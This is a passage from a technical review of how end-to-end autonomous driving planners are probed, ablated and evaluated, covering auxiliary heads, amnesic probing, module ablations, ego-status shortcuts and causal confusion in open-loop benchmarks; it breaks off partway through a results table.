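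The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because two heads can rely on the same channel but extract different information from it. The paper also gives no baseline, which is needed because two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. The traffic-rules task had the lowest similarity, yet retraining without it produced more red-light violations than leaving out any other task.

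### The diagnostic argument and its two gaps

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* makes the most careful case for using auxiliary outputs to explain failures. It says only that when the auxiliary head misses something, this "might suggest" that the planner was missing it too, and that caution is justified.

A head can fail to decode information that the representation contains. Kargar and Kyrki's heads draw an area of 40 by 40 metres in 64 by 64 pixels, so each pixel is about 60 centimetres wide. A pedestrian would fill roughly one of the 4,096 pixels. A head that never drew pedestrians would therefore have almost the same average score, even if the latent vector held their positions exactly.

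Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, measured how much the choice of decoder matters. A diffusion planner refines random noise step by step into a trajectory, so different random draws give different plans. The researchers generated 16 candidate plans per scene and trained simple decoders to pick the best one. With the planner Alpamayo 1.5 and a single camera, a randomly chosen candidate was on average 3.76 metres from the recorded path. A linear decoder given the coordinates of the finished trajectories did worse than chance, at 4.07 metres. A small neural network given the same coordinates reached 3.22 metres, so the coordinates did contain information about quality, but a weighted sum could not extract it.

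Larger predictors are not always more accurate, however. When the predictors received the planner's internal state after the first refinement step, the linear one had an error of 3.09 metres with about 74,000 parameters, while a network with 18.9 million parameters had an error of 3.22 metres. One decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, but the evidence is stronger if several kinds of decoder fail.

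The argument also has a gap in the other direction, because a planner can make almost no use of something that a head decodes perfectly. Suppose the latent representation consists of two numbers, the car's speed s in metres per second and the gap g to the vehicle ahead in metres, and the planner computes

planned speed = s + 0.01·(g − 40)

With s = 10 and g = 40, the planned speed is 10 m/s. A probe for the gap is always exact because it only has to copy g. Reducing g to 10 while keeping s at 10 puts the vehicle ahead one second away, but lowers the planned speed by only 0.3 m/s, to 9.7 m/s. Reducing s to 5 while keeping g at 40 lowers the planned speed by 5 m/s. The planner uses the gap, but far too little to avoid a collision.

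The probe's score would stay perfect if the factor 0.01 were 1 or 0, because the score is computed without the planner's formula. The same is true of the score of any probe or any auxiliary head on a side branch. A planner can easily learn such a small factor from recordings in which cars mostly keep their speed. Training on the planning error would then do little to make the encoder represent the gap accurately, since an error of 10 metres in g changes the plan by only 0.1 m/s. Adding an auxiliary head for the gap would train the encoder to represent it accurately, but the accurate estimate shown on the display would still barely affect the car.

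In the results from Zhang and colleagues, the planner did not fully use information that a probe could read from its representation. When the linear probe chose among the 16 candidates after the first refinement step, the average error was 17.8 per cent lower than with a random choice. The planner's internal state therefore already contained signs of which plans would turn out badly, but the nine remaining steps did not correct those plans.

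### Controls that make a probe more informative

Consecutive frames of a drive are nearly identical. If a researcher assigns frames to training and test sets at random, almost every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorising streets. Holding out whole drives prevents this. Zhang and colleagues kept all scenes from one clip or driving log together when they tuned their probes. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) did the same with source videos, so that clips taken at different times before the same collision were never on both sides of the split. Ishihara and colleagues split their 466,000 frames at random, so their validation errors may be lower than they would be on unseen drives. This does not affect their driving results, which come from fresh simulator runs.

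A control task checks how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own ability to memorise. The researcher invents a label unrelated to the scene, for example by tossing a coin for each street and giving every frame from that street the same result. If a probe scores 90 per cent on "pedestrian present" and 88 per cent on the coin tosses, the first score is weak evidence about how the network represents pedestrians. The evidence would be much stronger if the probe scored only 52 per cent on the coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version, refitting their probes after shuffling the quality labels among the candidates within each scene.

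It also helps to compare the probe with the model's output. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) fits linear probes for speed to frozen vision-language models for driving and compares their accuracy with that of the models' verbal answers to the same questions. If the probe is right where the answer is wrong, the information was in the network but did not reach the output. One can similarly compare a probe for the pedestrian with a driving model's planned trajectory.

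None of these controls involves changing what the planner receives, so none of them can establish use. Amnesic probing adds that step. The researcher fits a linear probe for, say, the gap, and takes the direction w in the latent space along which the probe reads it. With z measured from its average and w scaled to length 1, the edited representation is

z′ = z − (w·z)·w

The researcher repeats the removal until no new linear probe can predict the gap, then runs the unchanged planner on the remaining representation and measures how far the plan moves. This edit needs the same random-removal control as any other.

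In the toy model, this procedure gives the right answer as long as speed and gap vary independently. In recorded traffic they don't, because drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds. Suppose every driver in the data keeps a gap of four seconds, so g = 4s, and the averages are 10 m/s and 40 metres. A probe can then compute the gap from either number, and the usual fitting methods spread its weights over both. Erasing the probe's direction therefore sets both speed and gap to their averages in every scene. For a car at 5 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, this raises the planned speed from 4.8 m/s to 10 m/s. Of that 5.2 m/s change, 5 m/s comes from erasing the speed and only 0.2 m/s from erasing the gap, so the test greatly overstates how much the plan depends on the gap.

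Removing a random direction would not reveal this mistake, since a random direction in a large latent space would rarely coincide with speed. The experiment needs scenes that break the usual correlation between the two quantities, such as another car cutting in at close range.

### Feature maps that are easier to read, and safer driving

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the representation itself more readable. They started from TCP, a CARLA model that drives with one front camera, and added a loss that encourages its feature maps to be sparse and to respond to different places in the image. The loss rescales each map l so that its values ŝ add up to at most 1, takes the largest value at each image position across all maps, and adds these up with a minus sign:

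L_div = − Σᵢⱼ maxₗ ŝˡᵢⱼ

With two maps and two positions, the loss is −1 if both maps concentrate on the left position, because the largest values at the two positions are 1 and 0. It is −2 if one map concentrates on the left and the other on the right. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the maps towards different positions.

The researchers then drew heat maps of the image encoder's last layer and compared the highlighted pixels with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. Coverage, the share of boxed pixels that the heat map highlights, rose from 0.09 to 0.30 in one simulated town and by similar amounts in three others. The share of highlighted pixels that fall inside a box stayed at 0.01 to 0.02, as did the overlap score, which is the number of pixels that are both highlighted and boxed divided by the number that are either.

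Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the low scores to the objects' small size and to the model's use of other parts of the scene. The highlighted area also appears to have grown. If the heat map covers about three times as much of the objects while their share of the highlighted area stays the same, that area must be roughly three times as large, allowing for rounding and averaging. Much of the growth was on the road surface, where the overlap score rose from at most 0.02 to between 0.30 and 0.41. The higher coverage of pedestrians therefore comes partly from highlighting more of the image.

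The new model also drove better overall. Its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties, rose from 53.1 to 61.9 on a set of test routes called LAV and from 58.6 to 70.7 on the public CARLA leaderboard. The individual infractions, per kilometre, were less uniform:

| Infraction | LAV, TCP | LAV, new loss | Leaderboard, TCP | Leaderboard, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
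| Collision with a fixed object | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Red light | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stop sign | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability is correlated with fewer infractions. The evidence for even a correlation is weak, because it comes mainly from comparing one model with and without the new loss, and any two properties that differ between two models will appear correlated. The detailed results also fit the conclusion poorly. Coverage of vehicles rose in every town tested, but collisions with vehicles fell on one benchmark and rose on the other. Coverage of pedestrians rose sharply, but neither version had any pedestrian collisions on the leaderboard, so there was no room for improvement there.

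Infraction counts can change for reasons unrelated to perception. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn call the original TCP's better result at stop signs incidental, because it drove more slowly and hesitantly and so met the simulator's criterion for a stop more often. The modified model's improvements elsewhere could also have causes other than better use of the highlighted objects. The added loss changed the whole training process and may have improved the features and the driving separately.

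The paper also reports a more direct link, the correlation between the amount of highlighting and the steering command. For the steering derived from the planned trajectory, the correlation changed from −0.06 to +0.19, so highlighting accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in steering. For the model's other steering output, it changed from −0.22 to +0.12. Squaring these two figures gives a fall in explained variation from about 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent, although the paper describes the change as a threefold increase. Steering values run from −1 to 1, so a positive correlation may mean only that the heat maps were brighter in turns to one side.

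Like probes, the heat maps can't show whether the planner uses a feature. They are produced by EigenCam, which finds the dominant pattern in the encoder's features without reference to the steering or the trajectory. The heat map would therefore be the same even if the planner discarded every feature at the pedestrian's position. Testing whether the pedestrian features matter to this model would require suppressing them in the trained network and comparing the steering before and after.

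## Training with and without the auxiliary tasks

To find out what an auxiliary task contributes, a team can retrain the model without it and see whether the model drives worse. This training ablation takes much more compute than fitting a probe, because every version needs its own training run, but a probe only tests what the representation contains.

### What the comparison can isolate

Suppose that the model at the crossing has a side head for pedestrian segmentation. The team trains model A on planning and segmentation together, and model B on planning alone. Both learn from the same recordings, start from the same image backbone, train for the same number of steps and receive the same inputs when they drive. If the two models then drive the same routes, they produce

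model A: y = P_A(E_A(x), e)
model B: y = P_B(E_B(x), e)

Two models trained with and without an auxiliary segmentation task differ in both their encoders and their planners, because each planner learned to work with its own encoder. If the model trained with segmentation has fewer collisions, the task helped during training. The scores don't show whether the labels led the encoder to represent pedestrians or just improved its features in general. They also don't show what information the planner uses at run time, because the comparison doesn't change anything inside the trained model.

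A difference in scores between models trained with and without the auxiliary tasks may also be due to chance. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of one of its models on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one traffic scenario each. The model's success rate averaged 55.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. If two models vary that much and each is tested three times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points (2.6 × √(2/3)), so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Retraining each version from a new random seed would usually add more variation.

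Comparing models trained with and without an auxiliary task is easiest to interpret when the auxiliary head is a side branch, because removing it leaves the path from sensors to plan unchanged. If the planner uses the head's outputs or features, removing the head changes both what the encoder learns and what the planner receives. Many published ablations combine these two changes.

### UniAD's ablation

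UniAD passes queries from its tracking, mapping and forecasting modules to its planner. Hu and colleagues compared the complete model with one trained only to plan and with another trained on all the tasks, each with a separate head on the shared features. They scored the models' three-second plans in open loop on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city drives.

| Version of the model | Average distance from the human's path | Average collision rate |
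|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, as separate heads | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| All tasks, connected as in UniAD | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Adding the auxiliary tasks improved planning only when the planner was connected to them. In the model in the middle row, the labels for those tasks shaped the shared features, but the planner received nothing else from them, and its plans were no better than those of the model trained only to plan. The complete model, which has the connections, planned best, and people often cite this result as evidence that perception tasks help planning.

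UniAD's planner probably uses what the other modules send it to some extent. But the connected version also has more computation between the features and the plan. Its occupancy maps can also feed the optimiser that pushes a finished trajectory away from occupied cells, so some of the fall in collisions may come from that correction. A small improvement in open-loop distance is also weak evidence about driving, since a planner can score well on nuScenes by continuing the car's present motion.

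### Switching modules off after training

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues' (2024) study of UniAD's modules also introduced a model, PARA-Drive. Its perception and prediction heads run in parallel with the planner, all on the same BEV features. The heads and the planner train together, but the planner can run without the heads when the car drives, which makes the model nearly three times as fast.

The plan stays the same when the auxiliary tasks are off. This follows from the design, in which, as Holtz and colleagues note, the planner operates independently of those tasks. The informative result is that the model planned well by open-loop standards, although its planner never received a map, a forecast or an occupancy grid. A good plan on nuScenes therefore doesn't require those outputs at run time.

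Switching off the auxiliary heads after training can't show whether they were useful during training, because the shared features still reflect what was learned from the labels. Testing that requires a second model trained without the heads. Holtz and colleagues, who built their own system on PARA-Drive, kept object detection as the only auxiliary task and dropped the rest because early tests showed no clear closed-loop benefit. They give no figures for those tests, so this is only weak evidence.

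*DriveFoundry* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, comes closest to measuring both effects in one model. The model has a shared vision-language backbone and five tasks: perceiving the scene, naming the causes that matter for the decision, proposing trajectories, predicting what the cameras would see next, and scoring the proposals. It can drive on a fast path that runs only the proposing and scoring tasks, or run all five. The smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave these results in closed-loop simulation:

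| Trained on | Runs when driving | Close encounters | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path only | Fast path | 43.6% | 23.9% |
| All tasks | Fast path | 30.8% | 19.7% |
| All tasks | All tasks | 23.5% | 12.5% |

The first two rows use the same path through the network and the same amount of computation, so the improvement between them comes from training. The last two rows have the same training and differ in whether the extra tasks run. Training accounts for about two thirds of the total fall in close encounters (12.8 of 20.1 percentage points) but little more than a third of the fall in road departures (4.2 of 11.4). Training on the perception and causation tasks therefore helped the fast path even when those tasks were not running, and running them helped further.

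The second gain might come from additional computation rather than from what the tokens contain, because running everything uses almost eight times as many tokens as the fast path. An adaptive mode reached nearly the same driving results with 28 per cent of the full number of tokens, which makes this explanation less likely. Giving the planner the same number of tokens from an unrelated scene would be a better check.

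The same report adds the modules one at a time and tests them in open loop on 2,574 difficult examples. In these tests, every added module is both trained and active.

| Modules | Error of the chosen plan over 5 s | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | 1.93 m | 17.05% |
| + perception | 1.61 m | 16.38% |
| + causation | 1.57 m | 16.07% |
| + value | 1.46 m | 13.17% |
| + world | 1.47 m | 11.40% |

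Perception brought the plans closer to the recorded path but prevented few collisions, while the world module did the opposite. These figures depend on the order in which the modules were added, because a later module can only improve on what the earlier ones left undone. Perception might look less important if it had been added last. The baseline's errors of 0.66 metres at three seconds and 1.93 metres at five appear once as the error of the single chosen plan and once as the error of the best of six candidates. Those two measures would hardly ever agree to the centimetre, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The closed-loop rates don't depend on which label is correct.

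Adding causation lowers the collision rate in this table by only 0.3 points, but an average over ordinary traffic can hide a large effect in the few scenes where the right decision depends on that information. *DriveFoundry* also tested causation on two sets of 200 clips that pair visually similar scenes calling for different decisions, such as roadwork that blocks the lane and a barrier that stands beside it. A model with perception and action passed 60.5 per cent of the roadwork clips and 45.5 per cent of the stationary-vehicle clips. Adding causation raised these rates to 84.5 and 73.5 per cent.

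### Removing modules in closed loop

Ji and colleagues removed modules from UniAD and VAD and had the reduced models drive the Bench2Drive routes. Their simulator keeps running while the model computes a plan, so if a plan takes too long, the car holds its last steering and braking command while traffic moves on.

| Removed from UniAD | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.7 |
| Occupancy | 35.9 |
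| Map segmentation | 32.2 |
| Motion forecasting | 28.8 |
| Occupancy and map segmentation | 34.3 |
| Motion forecasting and map segmentation | 26.9 |
| Occupancy and motion forecasting | 17.2 |
| All three | 16.8 |

UniAD drove better without its occupancy module, whereas Hu and colleagues found that occupancy maps reduced collisions. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments differ in how much slow planning affects the result. The optimiser that uses the occupancy map runs when something is in the way and takes more than 150 milliseconds each time, so removing the module avoids delays when the car most needs to react quickly. When Ji and colleagues made the complete UniAD run at a steady three frames per second, it scored 35.6, about the same as the version without occupancy running at its natural, uneven speed. The higher score without the module is therefore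 weak evidence about whether the occupancy information was useful.

Removing the occupancy module raised the score by 5.2 points, and removing the motion forecasting module lowered it by 1.9. If these effects were independent, removing both should have left a score of about 34, but the actual score was 17.2. Testing only one removal at a time would therefore have led to the conclusion that neither module mattered much. A plausible explanation is that each module can partly stand in for the other, since both indicate where other road users will be in the next few seconds.

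When the model was trained without map segmentation, its score rose slightly, but 55 per cent of its collisions were with fixed structures, a far larger share than in the other versions. The car was evidently worse at avoiding fixed structures, and gains elsewhere hid this in the score, so it helps to look at the types of failure as well.

VAD lost more. Its score fell from 31.9 to 21.5 without the map module, to 19.7 without motion forecasting and to 17.6 without either. This is consistent with its architecture, in which the planner has no direct access to the BEV features and depends on the queries from those modules.

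Ji and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the models after each removal, which affects what the scores mean. If they did, the planner had a chance to find the missing information elsewhere, and a large drop in score means that it couldn't. If they didn't, the planner was missing inputs it had been trained on, and some of the drop may come from that disruption. They also report single scores, though a drop from 31 to 17 is too large to blame on chance alone.

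*MAP* (2025), which proposes a planner that relies mainly on online maps and ego status, found that its baseline lacked VAD's sensitivity. Disabling the outputs of several modules made the baseline's plans only marginally worse. The paper suggests that the baseline's architecture fails to use these outputs effectively, which is possible, but it doesn't test this. Its own simplified model leaves out tracking, motion and occupancy prediction, and the paper proposes restoring some of these to improve collision avoidance. So modules that barely affected the baseline's plans may still be useful.

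### Planners trained without perception labels

Some developers leave out perception labels from the start. In *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Li and Cui describe SSR, which uses the route command to condense the BEV grid into 16 vectors. SSR is trained without detection, mapping or forecasting labels. Alongside planning, it learns to predict its own features for the next moment, so the target for this task comes from the recording. On nuScenes, its plans had an average error of 0.75 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, and about half UniAD's collision rate.

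The comparison shows that a planner can match or beat UniAD's open-loop score without perception labels. It doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because SSR also differs from UniAD in its scene representation, its planner and its additional training task. A controlled test would add detection and map heads to SSR and change nothing else.

*Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*, by Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), contains a closer comparison. Their method, LAW, takes the current features and the planned trajectory and predicts the features that the encoder will produce a moment later. They applied it to one planner without perception labels and to another with them. On nuScenes, the version without labels had an average error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.30 per cent. The version with labels had 0.49 metres and 0.19 per cent. (These errors can't be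 set beside UniAD's or SSR's figures above, because the papers average over the three seconds differently.)

The version trained with labels planned better, although the label-free version was already good. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because one version uses features in the cameras' own perspective and the other uses a BEV grid. Li, Fan and colleagues also tested LAW in closed loop in CARLA, but the comparison between the two versions uses open-loop results from nuScenes.

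SSR and LAW both still use an auxiliary training task, which is to predict the next features. This task rewards an encoder for representing anything that moves predictably, including a pedestrian walking towards the road. These models are therefore evidence that a planner doesn't need hand-drawn boxes around pedestrians, but not that it can ignore pedestrians.

Closed-loop results also show that training with more kinds of label doesn't guarantee better driving. Holtz and colleagues list the labels used by a dozen systems on Bench2Drive. UniAD, with object and map labels, completed 16 per cent of the routes, while Hydra-NeXt, with no perception labels, completed 50 per cent. TF++, with labels for objects, maps, segmentation and depth, completed 67 per cent, and Holtz and colleagues' own strongest model completed 73 per cent with object labels alone. The systems differ in many other ways,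 so these results can't be used to determine how much any one label helps.

### The same features through a narrower opening

A training ablation can also keep the perception features fixed and vary the planner's access to them. Holtz and colleagues trained a BEV encoder on object detection, froze it, and then trained planners that differed only in how much of its 100 by 100 grid they could attend to. Some had no access to the left and right edges of the grid, and others received one combined vector for each square patch of cells.

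| What the planner could attend to | Vectors | Successful routes | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Edges hidden, but only when driving | 6,000 | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
| Edges hidden in training and driving | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| Edges hidden, patches of 2 × 2 | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Edges hidden, patches of 4 × 4 | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Edges hidden, patches of 5 × 5 | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

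The success rate was 21 points higher with the 4 by 4 patches than with the whole grid, while the features a detection head would read stayed the same. An observer would have learned nothing about this difference from the accuracy of a detection map computed from those features, and almost nothing from the open-loop error.

The second row is the most interesting for the question of influence. The planner had trained on the whole grid, and the researchers hid the edges only when it drove. Nothing else changed, so this is a run-time intervention, not a training ablation. The planner drove better without the edges, so it had been using something there that made its driving worse. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks from its training routes. Their pictures of the planner's attention fit this, with sharp peaks in distant or hidden parts of the scene. In one picture, the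 planner attends strongly to a traffic light, but the car still runs the red light.

Detail in the original features still mattered. When the encoder was trained to produce a coarse grid directly, giving the planner the same 375 vectors, only 40.4 per cent of routes succeeded. Collisions with fixed objects and departures from the lane rose more than sevenfold. Compression had a much smaller effect on recorded scenes in NAVSIM. Removing the patches lowered the PDM score by 1.0 point, and showing the edges again lowered it by 0.7.

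### When the tasks compete

Removing an auxiliary task can also help the planner by reducing conflict during training, regardless of the information the task provides. Perception and planning share the encoder's weights, and their errors may push the same weight in opposite directions. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026), Seo, Jeon and colleagues tried to reduce this conflict by giving each task its own weights.

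Training alternates between the two tasks. At each turn, the algorithm finds the unassigned weights that most strongly affect the current task's error, permanently assigns them to that task, and updates only the weights assigned to it. Halfway through training, it stops assigning weights. At the end, it merges the two tasks' weight changes into one network, keeping only the largest changes from each.

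Most of the experiments concern robots in crowds of pedestrians, with forecasting and planning as the two tasks. When the tasks had to share 30 per cent of their weights, the average planning error rose from 0.42 to 0.48 metres and the forecasting error from 0.59 to 0.65 metres. This is reasonably direct evidence that the tasks compete, at least in small networks.

They also applied the method to HiP-AD, a driving model that runs its tasks in parallel in a shared decoder. One group of losses covered object detection, mapping, motion forecasting and depth, and the other covered ego status and the planned trajectory. On Dev10, a small set of test routes from Bench2Drive, route completion rose from 90.6 to 96.0 per cent and the driving score rose from 85.9 to 86.6. The open-loop error fell from 1.10 to 0.99 metres, while the collision rate stayed at 0.16 per cent. Detection accuracy improved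 slightly, from 0.662 to 0.674.

Both tasks improved, as one would expect if they had been competing. But the driving score changed by less than a point, and Seo and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment. They compared their model with the published HiP-AD checkpoint, so a control would need the same additional training without separating the weights. So far, the evidence for a conflict between the tasks in HiP-AD is only suggestive.

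If such conflicts are common, an ablation score measures only a task's net effect. Suppose segmentation labels prevent four collisions in a thousand scenes by making pedestrians easier to detect, but cause four others by leaving the model less capacity for lane geometry. Removing the segmentation task would leave the collision rate unchanged, even though the planner had depended on the pedestrian features.

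### Two readings of a null result

Suppose model A is trained with pedestrian segmentation and model B without it, and they drive equally well over many routes and seeds. The planner may not need to know about pedestrians on these routes, perhaps because it can follow the vehicle ahead or because the tests contain too few pedestrians to matter. Alternatively, B may have needed the information and learned it without labels, because it had to reproduce the braking in the training data. The second explanation is believable because Jeon and colleagues found, using probes, that driving policies trained only to imitate people came to represent where other vehicles would go.

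Under the first reading, both cars may fail to brake when a pedestrian steps out at the crossing. Under the second, both may brake, and the segmentation map only displayed information the planner would have used anyway. More training runs can't distinguish the two readings, because the scores would be equal under both.

Amnesic probing of model B could distinguish between them. The team would use probes to check whether B's representation contains information about the pedestrian, then remove that information and see whether the plan changes.

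| Can probes find the pedestrian in B? | Does removing the information change B's plan? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and more than a random removal of equal size | B learned the information without labels and uses it |
| Yes | No | B represents the pedestrian, but its planner doesn't rely on what the probes found |
| No, with several kinds of probe | There is nothing identified to remove | B probably manages without it, or stores it in a form the probes miss |

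The test needs scenes where the pedestrian should change the plan and the model can't infer the right trajectory from the ego status alone. If the recorded driver has begun to brake, the car's falling speed may be enough to produce that trajectory. A scene where a pedestrian steps out in front of a car still moving at a steady speed is a much better test.

The team should run the same intervention on model A. Removing the pedestrian might change A's plan but not B's, even though their driving scores are equal. That would mean the labels changed what the planner relies on, and the test routes were too easy to show it.

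## Changing what the model sees

An engineer can also leave the trained model as it is and edit its input. For the crossing, this means running the model once on the camera frame x and once on an edited frame x′, with the same ego status e, and measuring how far the plan moves:

effect of the edit = d( P(E(x′), e), P(E(x), e) )

In the generic model, everything the cameras contribute to the plan passes through z. If replacing the camera images with blank ones barely changes the plan, the visual content of z had little influence in those scenes, however well a head or a probe could decode it. If the plan changes a lot, something visual mattered, but the result doesn't show which part of z carried the information, because a blank image changes z almost everywhere. A large change may also just reflect how unlike the training data a blank image is, so blanking is more informative when the plan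 barely changes.

### Planning from the car's own motion

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a planner that has no cameras or laser scanner. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a route command. A small network with two hidden layers turns these into a three-second trajectory. They compared it with published results for camera-based models on nuScenes:

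| Planner | Cameras | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Past path only | No | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Past path, acceleration | No | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| Past path, acceleration, velocity | No | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| All of these and the route command | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

The planner without cameras came closer to the human's path than VAD did. VAD had fewer collisions, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 samples. The route command also reveals part of the human's path, because it comes from the recording. It is "turn left" when the human driver will be more than two metres to the left within three seconds.

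This result shows that a planner can score well on nuScenes without seeing the road, but VAD is a different model, so it doesn't show that VAD ignores its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested VAD itself. It used the published VAD-Base model, which receives the ego status in its planner, and changed either the camera images or the speed input without retraining the model. It also added a measure of how often a plan crosses the edge of the road.

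| Input to VAD-Base | Average error | Collision rate | Plans crossing the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Images with artificial snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

(The unchanged model's collision rate differs from the one in the first table because Li and colleagues checked for collisions on a finer grid.)

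With blank images, VAD's detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but its planned path's average error relative to the human's path rose by only 9 centimetres. The error was still lower than the 0.72 metres for a version of VAD with working cameras but no ego status in its planner.

The errors also limit how far each edit could have moved the plan. The unedited plan is on average 0.37 metres from the human's path, and the plan with every camera blanked is 0.46 metres from it, so the two plans are between 0.09 and 0.83 metres apart on average. By the same reasoning, halving the speed moved the plan between 2.82 and 3.56 metres on average, at least three times as far as blanking every camera.

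A strong response to speed is reasonable, because a car can't change its speed instantly and any sensible plan starts from the current speed. The weak response to the images is worrying, although the images did have some effect. Collisions rose by more than half and kerb crossings by half, so in a small share of scenes the cameras had been keeping the plan away from an obstacle or the edge of the road. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes such a scene from a closed-loop test, in which a vision-language-action (VLA) model slowed down for a stationary car when it had its camera images but drove on without them.

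Ego status may also affect what the encoder learns. Li and colleagues built a simple planner and trained it with and without ego status. In the examples they show, the version without ego status has its strongest BEV features ahead of the car, while the version with ego status has them close around the car and often behind it. They suspect that ego status already explained most of the recorded driving, leaving the second version little to learn from the images.

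### How open-loop scores hide the problem

Li and colleagues classify 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data as driving straight ahead. In such scenes, continuing at the current speed is usually close to what the human driver did. A rule that always does this has an average error of 0.83 metres, lower than UniAD's without ego status in the same comparison. The rule's plans cross the kerb in 8.6 per cent of cases, against 1.9 per cent for UniAD, but kerb crossings don't affect the usual scores.

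Averaging also hides rare failures. If a pedestrian steps out in one scene in a thousand, and a planner that doesn't react ends up 6 metres from the human driver's path, its average error over all scenes rises by only 6 millimetres.

If the human driver in the recording began to brake for the pedestrian half a second ago, a planner that merely continues the deceleration in e will appear to be responding to the pedestrian. When the model drives the car itself, e contains no human braking for it to continue.

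The collision rate is also a flawed measure. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of the human drivers' trajectories counted as collisions, because the test drew obstacles on a grid of half-metre cells. Lowering the rate can make driving worse in other ways. In Li and colleagues' tests, UniAD's occupancy optimiser cut the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the share of plans crossing the kerb from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent.

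Averaging over all scenes can also hide a benefit. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to their own planner, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent. During turns, however, the collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. Turns make up about 13 per cent of the evaluation scenes, so they had little effect on the overall rate.

### Causal confusion

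The tendency to copy past motion is one case of a wider problem in learning from demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One model learns from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the first model fails because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car brakes.

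The recordings can't reveal this mistake, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. In the notation of causal inference, the model has learned

p( brake | light is on )

but safe driving depends on

p( brake | do(light is on) )

where "do" means that someone switches the light on by hand and leaves everything else alone. A human driver wouldn't brake because of that. An input test applies the same operation to the trained model: edit the light in the image and see whether the plan changes.

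De Haan and colleagues cite other researchers who trained the same architecture with and without the car's past path as input. The model with the past path predicted held-out human driving better. When the two models drove, however, it covered little more than half the distance the other did, with 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3 and 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, but the model with the past path did worse on all three driving measures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of causal confusion, in which a model repeats its previous action, the copycat problem. The rule that makes TransFuser creep forward after a long stop addresses one symptom of this problem.

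Like the dashboard light, speed results from what the driver has just done, but it also affects what the driver does next. Developers can't solve the problem simply by deleting the ego status from the input, because the planner needs that information.

### What later benchmarks changed

In response, NAVSIM filters out scenes that a constant-velocity plan handles well and scores plans with the PDM score instead of their distance from the human's path. Waymo's end-to-end benchmark concentrates on rare situations and, according to *RAP* (2025), ranks plans by a score based on human ratings. Bench2Drive has the model drive in closed loop through 44 types of interactive scenario, so the model's speed at each moment results from its own earlier decisions.

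These changes made ego status much less useful on its own. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists these PDM scores on the first edition of NAVSIM: 20.7 for constant velocity, 66.4 for a small network with only the ego status, and 93.7 for DrivoR, a strong camera-based model.

Löwens and colleagues then tested whether a model needs to see the current traffic to score highly. They stored the latent vectors that DrivoR's encoder produced on earlier drives, and where each was recorded. In a test scene, they withheld the camera images and gave the planner vectors from up to ten earlier drives that had passed within 20 metres. Those vectors can describe the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the pedestrians currently there.

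| Input to DrivoR's planner, besides ego status | PDM score | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 99.0 | 90.0 |
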